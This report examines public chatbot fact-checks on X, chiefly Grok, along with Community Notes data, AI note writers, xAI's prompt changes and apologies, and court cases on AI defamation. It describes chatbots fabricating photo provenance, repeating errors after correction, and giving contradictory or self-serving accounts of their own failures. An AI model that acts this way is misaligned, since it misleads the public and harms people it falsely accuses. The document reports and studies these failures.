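ChatGPT's answer was false, but it was specific enough to test. Lead Stories searched DVIDS, which is publicly available online, for pictures labeled "Afghanistan Evacuation" from the day ChatGPT had named (*Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan*, 2025). Neither of Newsom's pictures was among the 78 results.

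There was some reason to doubt the photographs. The Chronicle did not name the photographer and could say only that the troops appeared to be in the basements or loading docks of federal buildings. Readers also had no agency archive to check, although they had one for the pictures from Gaza. ChatGPT invented a complete provenance for the photographs, when the sensible response was to say that it was unclear where they came from.

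Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told NPR that ChatGPT had wrongly called the image fake when users submitted it, Michigan Public reports. The activist Laura Loomer separately claimed that Newsom had used an AI-generated picture, in a post that had 341,000 views within two days. Dirks used a detection tool that estimated a 0.1% chance that each photograph was AI-generated. Such tools can be wrong, but the result did not support Loomer's claim.

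ChatGPT's answer also shows a separation between writing a false statement and publishing it that is hard to see with Grok. OpenAI's model wrote the statement in a private chat, and a user decided to publish it. If she had not, only she would have been misled. When Grok made the same mistake under posts that shared the photographs, it published the answer itself, so the person who asked did not have to decide whether to publish it. As in London, the answers varied. Grok told another user that the pictures were real and cited the Chronicle, according to Daily Dot (2025).

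The woman who posted ChatGPT's answer later explained publicly that she had used ChatGPT, that a reverse image search had since led her to the Chronicle, and that the pictures were clearly not from Afghanistan. Cruz apparently gave no such explanation. The woman could have run the search just as quickly before posting, which could have spared her and Newsom the episode.

### Who should have checked

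Cole blames the people who share a bot's answer, pointing out that Grok retracted its claim about Boston while Downing did not retract hers. There is a good case for this view, because anyone who turns a bot's wrong date into an accusation of fraud is making a further claim and ought to have evidence for it. The draft note did not include a claim that MSNBC had intended to mislead anyone, and Grok's answer about the London video did not mention dishonesty by the police. The distinction is less clear in the Boston case, because That's Nonsense reports that Grok also told users MSNBC was misleading its viewers.

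The objection is that many users asked Grok because they wanted to check the videos. A reverse image search is a better way to do that, but people have to know it exists, and a user who finds no earlier copy could reasonably wonder whether Grok has access to something the search engine doesn't.

X encourages that belief by placing the bot in the thread where people are arguing about the facts. Seeing Grok get something right can encourage it too. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how Senator Ted Cruz shared footage that was several years old during the Los Angeles protests in June, and Grok correctly told users that it probably dated from May 2020. People who saw that correction had some reason to trust Grok in October.

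xAI has described its technology more modestly to other audiences. Its documentation calls one of its vision tools an "experimental playground rather than a precise tool", according to Alex Mahadevan of MediaWise, whom ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) quotes. He says that Grok should never be trusted on its own to verify a photo or video. Yet in March 2026, months after the mistakes in London and Boston, Musk was still encouraging people to fact-check posts with it. A company that promotes a tool for a purpose cannot put all the blame on users who use it for that purpose, even if its help page warns them about errors.

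Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute want chatbots to show a pop-up during unfolding incidents, warning that their answers are unreliable. The pop-up would help the person asking, but it would not appear in screenshots taken by other users, so public replies would need the warning in their text. xAI would have to add one sentence to each reply, and the warning would make Grok look less useful during the events when people most want it.

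The two views are compatible, because blaming one party does not excuse the other. xAI was in the best position to prevent the mistakes, since one change to Grok would affect every later reply. X's invitation to rely on Grok is a reasonable defence for someone who repeats an answer to a few friends, but a much weaker one for Cruz, a senator with a staff and a large audience who was making an accusation of dishonesty. The defence also stops applying once the true date is known, because the person who spread the false one can then correct it.

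Whether officials acknowledge using a chatbot may depend on who can demand an answer. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* recounts that the chief constable of West Midlands Police had to acknowledge that the force relied on Microsoft's Copilot for a report on its decision to ban Israeli football fans. Cruz faced questions from a fact-checking website, and his office could leave them unanswered.

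## Corrections, deletions and apologies on X

Grok eventually gave the right date for the Boston footage, but people who had read the wrong date on Facebook had no way of knowing that. Most ways of correcting a public reply have this weakness, because the correction and the error reach different people.

X users, fact-checkers and xAI have relied on five methods to deal with Grok's faulty replies. Grok can correct itself by contradicting an earlier answer in a later reply. xAI can delete the reply, or it can change the model or its instructions. Users can attach a Community Note, and fact-checkers can publish an article. None of these is a retraction, in which the operator withdraws a statement and marks the withdrawal where the statement appeared.

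| Method | Who decides | Whom it reaches | The wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Nobody; it depends on what a user asks next | Mainly the user who objected | Stays as it was |
| Deletion | xAI | Nobody who has already read the reply | Disappears, but screenshots survive |
| Community Note | Volunteer writers and raters | Later readers of the post that carries the note, and some earlier ones | Stays, with a note only if volunteers put one there |
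| Fact-checker's article | The fact-checking organisation | Its own readers, and later askers if Grok finds it | Stays as it was |
| New model or instructions | xAI | People who ask afterwards | Stays as it was |

When Grok corrects itself, it tends to do so in a reply to someone who has already spotted the mistake, and people who read the first answer and left the thread have no reason to come back. Grok may also repeat a mistake after someone objects. In July 2025, it blamed federal budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods. A user pointed out that the budget bill had only just become law and would not take effect until 2026, but Grok repeated the claim, Gizmodo reported. Even when Grok accepts a correction, it may make the same mistake in another thread, as it did with the photographs from Gaza.

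### How often a note appears

A displayed Community Note sits on the questioned post itself, so it could make up for a wrong answer further down the thread. Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren measured how often that happens in *Fact-check?*, dated October 2026. They took a 10% random sample of the replies that tagged Grok with a standard phrase such as "is this true" in January and February 2026, and matched the resulting 47,899 requests with X's public record of Community Notes as of 1 October.

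Excluding replies and posts that were no longer available, people had asked Grok about 29,294 posts. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of them, but only 968 posts, or 3.3%, had a displayed note. That note typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, whereas Grok answered in about a minute. Only 55 of the 968 posts had a displayed note before anyone asked Grok. Even among the fifth of posts with the most likes, only 6.2% had a displayed note.

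Many of these posts did not need correcting. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true and the rest false. A note was displayed on 7.0% of the posts it called false and 1.6% of those it called true. Because Grok's verdicts can be wrong, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample independently. It agreed with about 80% of the "false" verdicts that it could resolve. Even if the other 20% were all mistakes, notes would have covered fewer than one in ten of the posts that Grok rightly called false.

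The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the American midterms that NewsGuard examined in October. Wack and Warren had earlier found no displayed note on 93.0% of the posts in their sample that Grok called false. The studies selected posts in very different ways, so the match is partly luck, but both suggest that readers should not expect a note to appear.

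*Needs More Ratings* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that when notes did appear, about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened.

Grok often gives readers little information they can use to check its answers. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. Vague or missing sources also make errors harder to correct later. If a newspaper corrects its article, a reader can find the correction when Grok's answer names the newspaper, but not when it cites only "multiple reports".

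### Notes that confirm a post

Contributors who write a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". X displays only notes in the first category. A "not misleading" note goes to other raters as background information, however highly they rate it. Wack and Warren found this rule in both the programme's published code and its documentation.

Contributors showed interest in writing and rating confirming notes. They wrote 2,981 on the questioned posts, and 60.6% of the ratings on these notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. X displayed none of the 2,981. It had stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022 because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It began giving them a status again later that year but didn't let them qualify for display, though it says it plans to allow this.

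The rule is a serious handicap for someone whose genuine picture Grok has called fake. For example, Grok dated the London police video to 2020. A contributor could have written a note under the video confirming that officers had filmed it that afternoon, but the public would never have seen that note. A note repeating Grok's error could have appeared there if enough raters from both sides had believed it. Contributors could publicly challenge the error only by adding notes, one at a time, to Grok's replies or to the posts that repeated them.

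Professional fact-checkers rarely rate claims as true either. Wack and Warren calculated that true verdicts made up 8% of the output of 39 English-language organisations. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, at 73.7%. But fact-checkers can still confirm that something is true by checking the bot's denial of it, as they did with the Gaza photographs.

Displaying confirmations could mislead readers, because a real video can support a dishonest argument and readers might take "this footage is genuine" as approval of everything in the caption. Wack and Warren suggest testing whether confirming notes increase belief in accurate posts without also increasing belief in misleading ones. X could reduce the risk by starting with only notes that confirm where and when a picture was taken, which is what people wanted to know about the pictures from Gaza, London and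 Boston.

### Notes on Grok's own replies

Contributors can correct Grok in this way because X allows notes "on any post", according to its help page. Users attached one to Grok's reply about the burning drainage canals in Tehran, but it is much harder to get enough ratings for a note on an ordinary reply.

Wack and Warren's sample included 5,384 questioned posts that were themselves replies, and only one had a displayed note. That rate, about 0.02%, is nearly 180 times lower than the rate for posts that started a thread. Users had doubted all of these replies enough to ask about them, so indifference cannot fully explain the shortage of notes.

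The figure covers replies that people questioned, whoever wrote them, so it does not directly measure notes on Grok's answers. But few people see Grok's answers either. In late 2025, the median reply from Grok had 20 views after two days. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it. If the ratings had to come from those 20 viewers, half of them would need to be registered contributors who rated the note. X also sends contributors notifications asking them to rate notes, so ratings can come from other people, but those volunteers have more visible posts to deal with.

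Grok can also repeat a falsehood across many replies, whereas a human usually posts it once and one note covers it. Grok answered 312 times about the fabricated airport video, and contributors would have needed a separate note for every wrong answer. Community Notes works best on a small number of posts with large audiences, but Grok produces many replies with small audiences.

### Notes written by AI

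X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting anyone build an AI program to write them. It announced the scheme in July 2025 and admitted the first program on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and their co-authors, who run Community Notes at xAI, describe the safeguards as they stood in June 2026.

A new AI writer must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must get past a filter for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings also estimates whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion, and too many low scores disqualify the writer.

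Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate. X calculates the hit rate by subtracting the notes that raters rejected from those they approved and dividing by the total, leaving out notes with too few ratings to judge. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers have 10.4% of their adequately rated notes approved and 9.0% rejected, which would give them a hit rate of 1.4%.

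None of the admission checks tests whether a note is true. The link check would pass a page that has nothing to do with the claim, and BBC Verify found that the draft note about Boston cited such a page. A bot that does well by the programme's own measure can still write a draft that does a lot of damage when shared as a screenshot. Indicator found in 2025 that the bot behind the Boston draft was the top contributor to Community Notes, with 1,143 notes, of which raters had approved 174.

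xAI runs the largest AI writer itself, under the name Community Writer, and gives it stricter checks. It uses two versions of Grok to draft notes, and further models to reject the weak ones. One of these compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. If the note claims that a picture is old or out of context, a cited page must show exactly the same picture.

The same rule would have blocked Grok's false denials about Gaza, London and Minab. xAI already runs such a check on notes, so it can hardly argue that one is impractical for Grok's replies, though it would make them slower and more expensive. X also requires every note from an AI writer to include a link to a source, and most of Grok's replies would fail that requirement.

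After submitting notes, the Community Writer checks on them every minute and may delete one after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed. This saves raters' time and removes some bad drafts from view sooner, so people have less opportunity to screenshot them.

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using 22% of the ratings. On posts where both it and another writer had proposed a note that stayed up, it was first 60% of the time. Across all writers, the number of notes displayed per day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one.

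These figures measure approval by raters, and the people who report them built the system. An outside test supports the figures, with some qualifications. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, since AI writers could then work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes attract fewer ratings. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where Grok's readers most need help.

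When someone writes "@grok is this true?" under a post, X now counts the question as a sign that the post may be misleading, and can add it to the list of posts that AI writers can choose to write notes on. The person asking may therefore help later readers even if Grok's own answer is poor.

Grok's replies are unlikely to benefit. The Community Writer skips most posts that seem too obscure to collect ten ratings, and Grok's typical reply is that obscure. The Community Writer also runs on Grok models, so it may repeat the public bot's mistakes. If a reply from Grok and a note drafted by Grok agree about a picture, they are not two independent assessments. Readers may not realise that Grok drafted the note, because the label identifying it as AI-generated appears on the rating form and the note's detail page.

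### What xAI did in May and July 2025

Changing the bot's instructions is the fastest way to improve all its later replies. Correcting something the model has learned takes much longer. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that removing a single false fact from a model would be time-consuming and technically difficult. Neither change helps people who have already read the mistake. In 2024, before Grok posted in threads, five American secretaries of state complained that it was giving false election information. The company took ten days to fix this, they told Fortune (2024), and by then users had shared the answers with millions of people on several platforms.

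Instructions are also easy to change for the worse. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this under his own name. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025).

It happened again three months later, on 14 May 2025, when Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Guzdial suspected that someone had added text to the bot's instructions. The next day, xAI confirmed an "unauthorized modification" but did not name the person responsible. By then many of the replies had disappeared from X. The company promised to publish the bot's instructions, stop employees from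 changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Because the company had published Grok's instructions, journalists could read that line when the antisemitic posts appeared on 8 July, as Czopek (2025) did for PolitiFact. xAI instead blamed an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which it said had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. If so, the lines responsible came from a part of the system that the published page did not cover, and nobody outside the company could have spotted them.

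The promised monitoring did not prevent a long delay in switching the bot off. According to the statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reproduces, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the public bot, which would have been at about 3 pm on 8 July. Staff had noticed the replies that morning, so by the company's timeline the bot stayed on for at least about three more hours. They could have switched it off first and then looked for the cause.

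xAI's explanation was unusually detailed for a company in this position, but incomplete. It said the old instructions had made Grok echo hateful posts in the same thread. The historian Angus Johnston objected on Bluesky that in one of the most widely shared examples, nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, and several users had argued against it.

Deleting the posts was right in this case. Readers did not need a factual correction to an antisemitic insult, and leaving it up would have prolonged the harm. But when a bot gets a date wrong, deleting the post does not correct the people who believed it. Deletion also removes evidence that someone the bot wrongly accused may need for a complaint, and that researchers need to measure how often the bot fails. For factual errors, xAI would do better to leave the reply up with a visible correction.

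### Apologies from the bot's account

The July apology appeared on the @grok account, where the bot also posts its replies. Engadget attributed it to the Grok team, while Willison credited it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler" (the bot had given itself that name during the episode). The wording and technical detail leave little doubt that people at xAI wrote it, but readers had to infer this. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in the days before the apology, the same account had been answering critics with lines like "truth ain't always comfy".

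The confusion matters because a chatbot asked about its own conduct will usually answer, whether or not it has any information. On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the @grok account. According to Gizmodo, Grok gave at least three contradictory explanations when users asked why. Readers could have mistaken any one of them for an official statement if it was quoted alone.

In August 2026, some people using Grok on its own website received gibberish. One had asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". The Grok account on X, which still worked normally, apologized to a user, called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch" and said xAI's status page showed no incidents. xAI itself did not answer a request for comment from the technology site TechCrunch. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, relayed TechCrunch's report.

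Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) attributed the explanation to the Grok account and warned readers not to rely on a chatbot's account of its own faults. Other articles presented it as a company statement. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) told French readers that xAI had spoken of a rare and temporary bug. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had said its services remained operational. That is easier to defend because the status page belongs to xAI, but a page that lists no incidents does not show that the company has looked into a complaint.

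The claim then appeared in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's entry, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), states that xAI acknowledged the fault as a temporary bug. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. So it appears that a chatbot supplied the explanation and a second AI system attributed it to xAI. No named person at the company had confirmed anything to TechCrunch.

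When a company apologises, it normally accepts that it did something wrong, and people can hold it to what it says. Babuschkin's February 2025 statement, for example, could have embarrassed him if it had proved false. Nobody is held to an apology the bot generates. Such an apology may also make one from the company less likely, because a story that already contains an explanation and a "sorry" looks complete, and reporters have less reason to keep asking.

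xAI can speak for itself when it chooses to. Two weeks after the gibberish, it apologised under its new name for an outage, as Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported for Engadget. It could prevent most of the confusion by issuing statements only from its corporate account, and by having Grok answer questions about its own failures with a link to that account. Until then, journalists can write "the chatbot posted" instead of "xAI said".

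### What a retraction would involve

Many newspapers correct an online article by adding a dated note explaining what was wrong and leaving the article up. Readers who return to the article or follow an old link to it can then see the correction. The code that most British newspapers follow requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and "with due prominence".

Even a prominent correction does not undo an error completely. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the reports supplied a different cause, such as arson.

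The finding suggests that a retraction should give the correct facts. Saying that Jehad Alshrafi took the picture in Gaza's Shati camp on 23 July 2025 would work better than "Our earlier answer about this photograph was wrong", which leaves readers with nothing to put in place of Yemen. The finding also suggests that a bot should avoid the mistake in the first place, since no later correction is likely to remove all of its effects.

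Labelling the original reply would be the most useful change, because everyone who opened the thread afterwards would see the label, and it would appear in any new screenshot. X already revises some AI-written texts after people object to them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a pilot called Collaborative Notes, in which contributors rate an AI draft and suggest changes, and the system may replace the draft with a new version.

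Somebody would have to decide which replies deserve a label, and xAI has an interest in finding few. Displayed notes would partly solve this, because volunteers have already approved them. Wack and Warren found 152 posts that Grok had called true and that carried a displayed note. More than half of the notes on those posts disputed the central claim, so either Grok or the note was wrong. X could automatically attach such a note to every Grok reply about the same post, which would also deal with the 312 separate answers. The sample covers a tenth of the requests, so there are probably no more than a few dozen such conflicts a day, few enough for employees to review.

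That would not help with false denials, because the questioned post is accurate and no note can appear on it. In those cases, xAI could accept a published fact-check or confirmation from the news agency that owns the picture.

Labels can backfire, however. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. If xAI marked a few hundred replies as wrong, readers might assume that somebody had checked the millions of others. A line in every reply stating that nobody has reviewed the reply would reduce this risk.

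Notifications would reach readers who never return to the thread. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, X already notifies users who liked, reposted or answered a post if it later receives a note that stays visible for 24 hours, and Musk has said that X will also send them direct messages. X could likewise notify the person who asked for a reply that proved wrong and anyone who reposted or quoted it. It should also notify the author of the questioned post, who may be facing accusations because of the reply. People who only read the reply, or saw a screenshot elsewhere, would still miss the correction.

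A public error log would let outsiders see patterns in Grok's errors. Each entry could link to the reply and give the correct information, the cause if known, and the number of similar replies. The log could leave out the names of people Grok had falsely accused, to avoid repeating the accusations. The closest existing equivalent is Indicator's dashboard of the most questioned posts, but Indicator has no access to xAI's records and cannot say why an answer was wrong.

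A log kept by the operator can omit errors. In August 2026, the status page listed no incident while users were receiving gibberish. The log would be more credible if outsiders could submit errors and xAI had to publish its reasons for rejecting any submission.

xAI could introduce all of this without asking another company, because it shares an owner with the platform. Perplexity is in a weaker position. It can delete what its bot posts on X or reply with a correction, but only X can add a label to the original post or notify the people who shared it.

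## Campact v. xAI and the American libel suits

xAI decides for itself whether to delete or correct a reply from Grok, unless a court intervenes. In September 2025 a German court did intervene over a single public reply, at the request of an association that said Grok had misdescribed it. American courts have dealt with more suits over chatbots' false statements, but mostly about private answers and search results.

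### The Hamburg order

On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a German-speaking user with a list of five organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. Campact, which runs political campaigns, was fourth. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from federal funds, and cited the television news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports without identifying a broadcast or document. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact is funded by private donations and does not have the tax privileges that German law gives to charities.

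Campact asked the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) for an injunction. The court gave its reasons in nine short paragraphs in its order of 23 September (LG Hamburg, 2025, case number 324 O 461/25).

The court held that it had jurisdiction because Grok had posted in German, under a German post, for German readers, about a German association. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* that the court relied on these features and not on X's general availability in Germany. Jurisdiction would have been harder to establish over an English reply about Campact in an American thread. The judges then ruled without a hearing, partly because the post was still online.

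The court then found that an average reader would take the post to mean that Campact received government money. That is a statement of fact, because evidence can show whether it is true.

Normally, a person who complains of a false statement has to show that it is false. German law shifts this burden to the other side if the statement damages the person's reputation, and the court found that this one did in its context. xAI therefore had to show that Campact received state money, but it submitted nothing on the point when given the opportunity to respond. Campact denied receiving any, directly or indirectly, so the court treated the statement as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings.

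It made no difference to the court that an AI had written the post. The court thought users of X would give Grok's answers particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts.

The court held that xAI was responsible for the post as the operator of the account, and that it had at least adopted the statement by presenting it there. Under German law, a party adopts a statement by presenting it as its own, and is then responsible for it regardless of who wrote it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies this rule when a company has visibly taken responsibility for content on its website, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, but it advises courts to be cautious about finding adoption.

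The Hamburg court addressed this in only two sentences, and xAI could have contested it. Its best argument would have been that everyone on X knows @grok is a bot, so no reasonable user believes that somebody at xAI has read and approved each reply. But caution about adoption makes most sense when the words have another author whom the injured person can sue, such as a reader whose letter a newspaper prints. Grok's sentence about Campact had no author other than xAI, since the user had only prompted it.

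The order forbids xAI from making or spreading the statement. For each future breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The court did not fine xAI for the original post, award Campact damages or require a correction, but it did order xAI to pay the costs of the proceedings.

The order also settles less than its firm language suggests. It is an interim measure, and heise online reported that xAI could still contest it and that the main proceedings were pending. Hogan Lovells lists the status of the case as unknown. xAI submitted nothing on Campact's finances, so the court did not have to weigh competing evidence about them. The ban refers to one specific post, but Grok composes a new answer each time someone asks. German courts usually extend such bans to other wordings with the same core meaning, but the Hamburg order does not discuss how this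 would work for a bot.

After the order, heise online tested Grok, which correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. It mentioned that false claims to the contrary were circulating, but acknowledged its own part in them only when asked.

### Google's AI overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court examined many of the same questions at much greater length, this time in a case that the defendant contested. The case, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summary that appeared when someone searched for their online shop's name with the German word for "scam", an addition suggested by Google's search box. The summary began with "Yes" and included accusations that the business lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. It also linked the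 publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. One of its cited sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it merely ran a search engine and displayed other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine operator has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court replied that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google's AI had written it in its own words and structure, and some of the accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Because the summary was Google's own statement, the court found that Google could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

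This reasoning fits Grok's public replies well, perhaps better than the brief remarks on adoption in Hamburg. Grok wrote that a photograph taken in Gaza in 2025 showed a Yazidi girl in 2014, a claim no caption or article had made before. If the girl's photographer had wanted to sue, there would have been no earlier author to sue. The Munich judges likewise reasoned that the owners of the linked websites had not made the accusations, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no adequate remedy against anyone.

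Google argued that such liability might make it impossible to run AI in search engines. This was a serious argument, because a company that is liable for every sentence its model composes, even when it has not been careless, takes on a large risk. The court noted that Google had asserted the point at the hearing without substantiating it. It added that people can search the internet without AI summaries, so the reasons for protecting search engines did not extend to the summaries. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a bot in a comment thread.

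The court refused some of the publishers' requests, including a ban on a statement that they worked with a particular debt collector. The statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. A photographer could likewise have to prove the error if a bot gave the wrong date for a picture without suggesting any dishonesty. News agencies could often do so from their archives, but an amateur who filmed a protest on a phone might find it harder.

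Google also pointed out that the offending summaries no longer appeared. One later version warned users not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firms. The court wasn't satisfied, because Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the summaries reappeared and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the accusations. Grok's return to its error about the photograph of the girl in Gaza supports that caution.

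Heise online suggested that xAI could not rely on freedom of expression or of the press. The Munich court, by contrast, accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave this less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not reflect any person's convictions.

The Munich judgment is also an interim ruling by a regional court. The two decisions show how German courts may treat later cases, but neither binds other courts. They concerned an association and companies, and, as the Munich judges noted, European data protection law covers only natural persons. An individual whom Grok describes wrongly might therefore have additional claims that these decisions did not need to examine.

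### What an American plaintiff has to prove

A German court can issue injunctions like these without finding the company at fault. American libel suits usually seek money for harm already done, and the plaintiff has to prove more. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four elements: a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, publication to a third party, fault, and harm to reputation. For private individuals, fault generally means negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

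The best-known American decision concerns a private answer. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds that the law firm Haynes Boone sets out. A court could rule differently on each ground if the chatbot had replied publicly.

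OpenAI argued from the beginning that Riehl knew the answer was false and that its terms of use warned of errors (Ballard Spahr, 2024). Judge Cason agreed that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document he linked to. He had the real complaint to compare with the answer, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within about ninety minutes that the answer was untrue.

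Almost none of this applies to a stranger who comes across a Grok reply. The stranger may never have used the bot, has no document to check the reply against, and may see only a screenshot. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, readers moved their beliefs towards a chatbot's verdict, which suggests that many people take such replies as fact. xAI's best response would be that the public now knows chatbots make mistakes, and that Grok often hedges with words like "likely".

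The statement also has to be about the plaintiff, which may exclude many of the errors described in this report. When Grok wrongly said that a picture of a starving boy was taken in Yemen, it named neither the photographer nor the newspaper that published the picture. The photographer would have to persuade a court that readers understood the reply as an accusation against him. Grok also linked an X account to "propaganda tactics" for posting a genuine picture. The account's owner would have a better claim, though xAI could argue that "propaganda" is an opinion.

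**Publication.** One recipient can be enough if the law treats the company as the speaker, but plaintiffs who complain about private answers still have to show that somebody else received the statement. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who sued Google in Delaware over statements by its chatbots, had to rely partly on a chatbot's own answer that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, allowed him to use the figure for now, because at that stage a Delaware plaintiff has to show only that his version is possible.

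A plaintiff suing over a public reply can produce a link, a time and X's count of views. This is much better evidence than a private chat provides, as long as somebody saves it before the reply disappears. But most replies get few views, so a defendant can easily argue that hardly anyone read the statement.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault simply for releasing a program it knew could invent facts. The court rejected this argument. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters had no expert of his own to contradict that testimony. The court also treated him as a public figure for these purposes and found no evidence of actual malice.

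xAI could make the same defence, and it could add that nobody can review millions of replies in advance. A private individual would have an interesting answer, because Quinn Emanuel notes that courts often consider which safeguards were available and whether the defendant used them. xAI's own note-writing program may not call a picture old unless a cited page shows exactly the same picture. A plaintiff could ask why Grok published such claims about pictures without that check. This would not prove negligence, but it would give a jury more to consider than the general fact that chatbots make mistakes.

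Walters admitted that ChatGPT's answer had not harmed him. The only person who received it had been sceptical all along. By contrast, the Minnesota company Wolf River Electric says customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI overview contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River is claiming at least $110 million.

A false public reply is more likely than a private one to reach an employer or a customer, but its spread can also make it harder to show what caused the harm. In the Boston case, MSNBC would have had to separate the effect of Grok's replies from the effects of the draft note, the screenshots and a senator's post.

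### Grybniak and the other suits

Sergii Grybniak's 2026 suits against Google and X are more relevant to Grok than Walters's suit, even though they may not involve a public reply. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A federal court ruled against him on registration but did not decide the fraud allegations. He then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final judgment required him to pay $100,000.

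*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes Grybniak's allegations. Grok allegedly told a user who asked about him that, according to the SEC and a federal court ruling, he had committed securities fraud. The part about the SEC seems to be right, but no court had made that finding. Grybniak says that both companies' AI products continued to make such statements after he told the companies about the errors.

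He has a straightforward argument that a court ruling is different from an accusation. Anyone deciding whether to do business with him would care about the difference, and a journalist who confused the two could expect a complaint. X can argue that the regulator did accuse him of fraud, which was already damaging, and that the error did little further harm. American libel law generally allows inaccuracies if the gist of the statement is correct.

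The dispute resembles ordinary libel cases against newspapers, in which the parties often argue over whether an article overstated the contents of a document. Because Grok turned an allegation in a real lawsuit into a finding, as human readers also do, better models may not eliminate this kind of mistake soon.

| Case | Alleged false statement | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
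| Battle v. Microsoft | An aerospace educator was a convicted terrorist | Ordered into arbitration, October 2024 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the attack on the US Capitol | Settled, August 2025 |
| LTL LED (Wolf River) v. Google | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | Returned to Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google's motion to dismiss failed, July 2026 |
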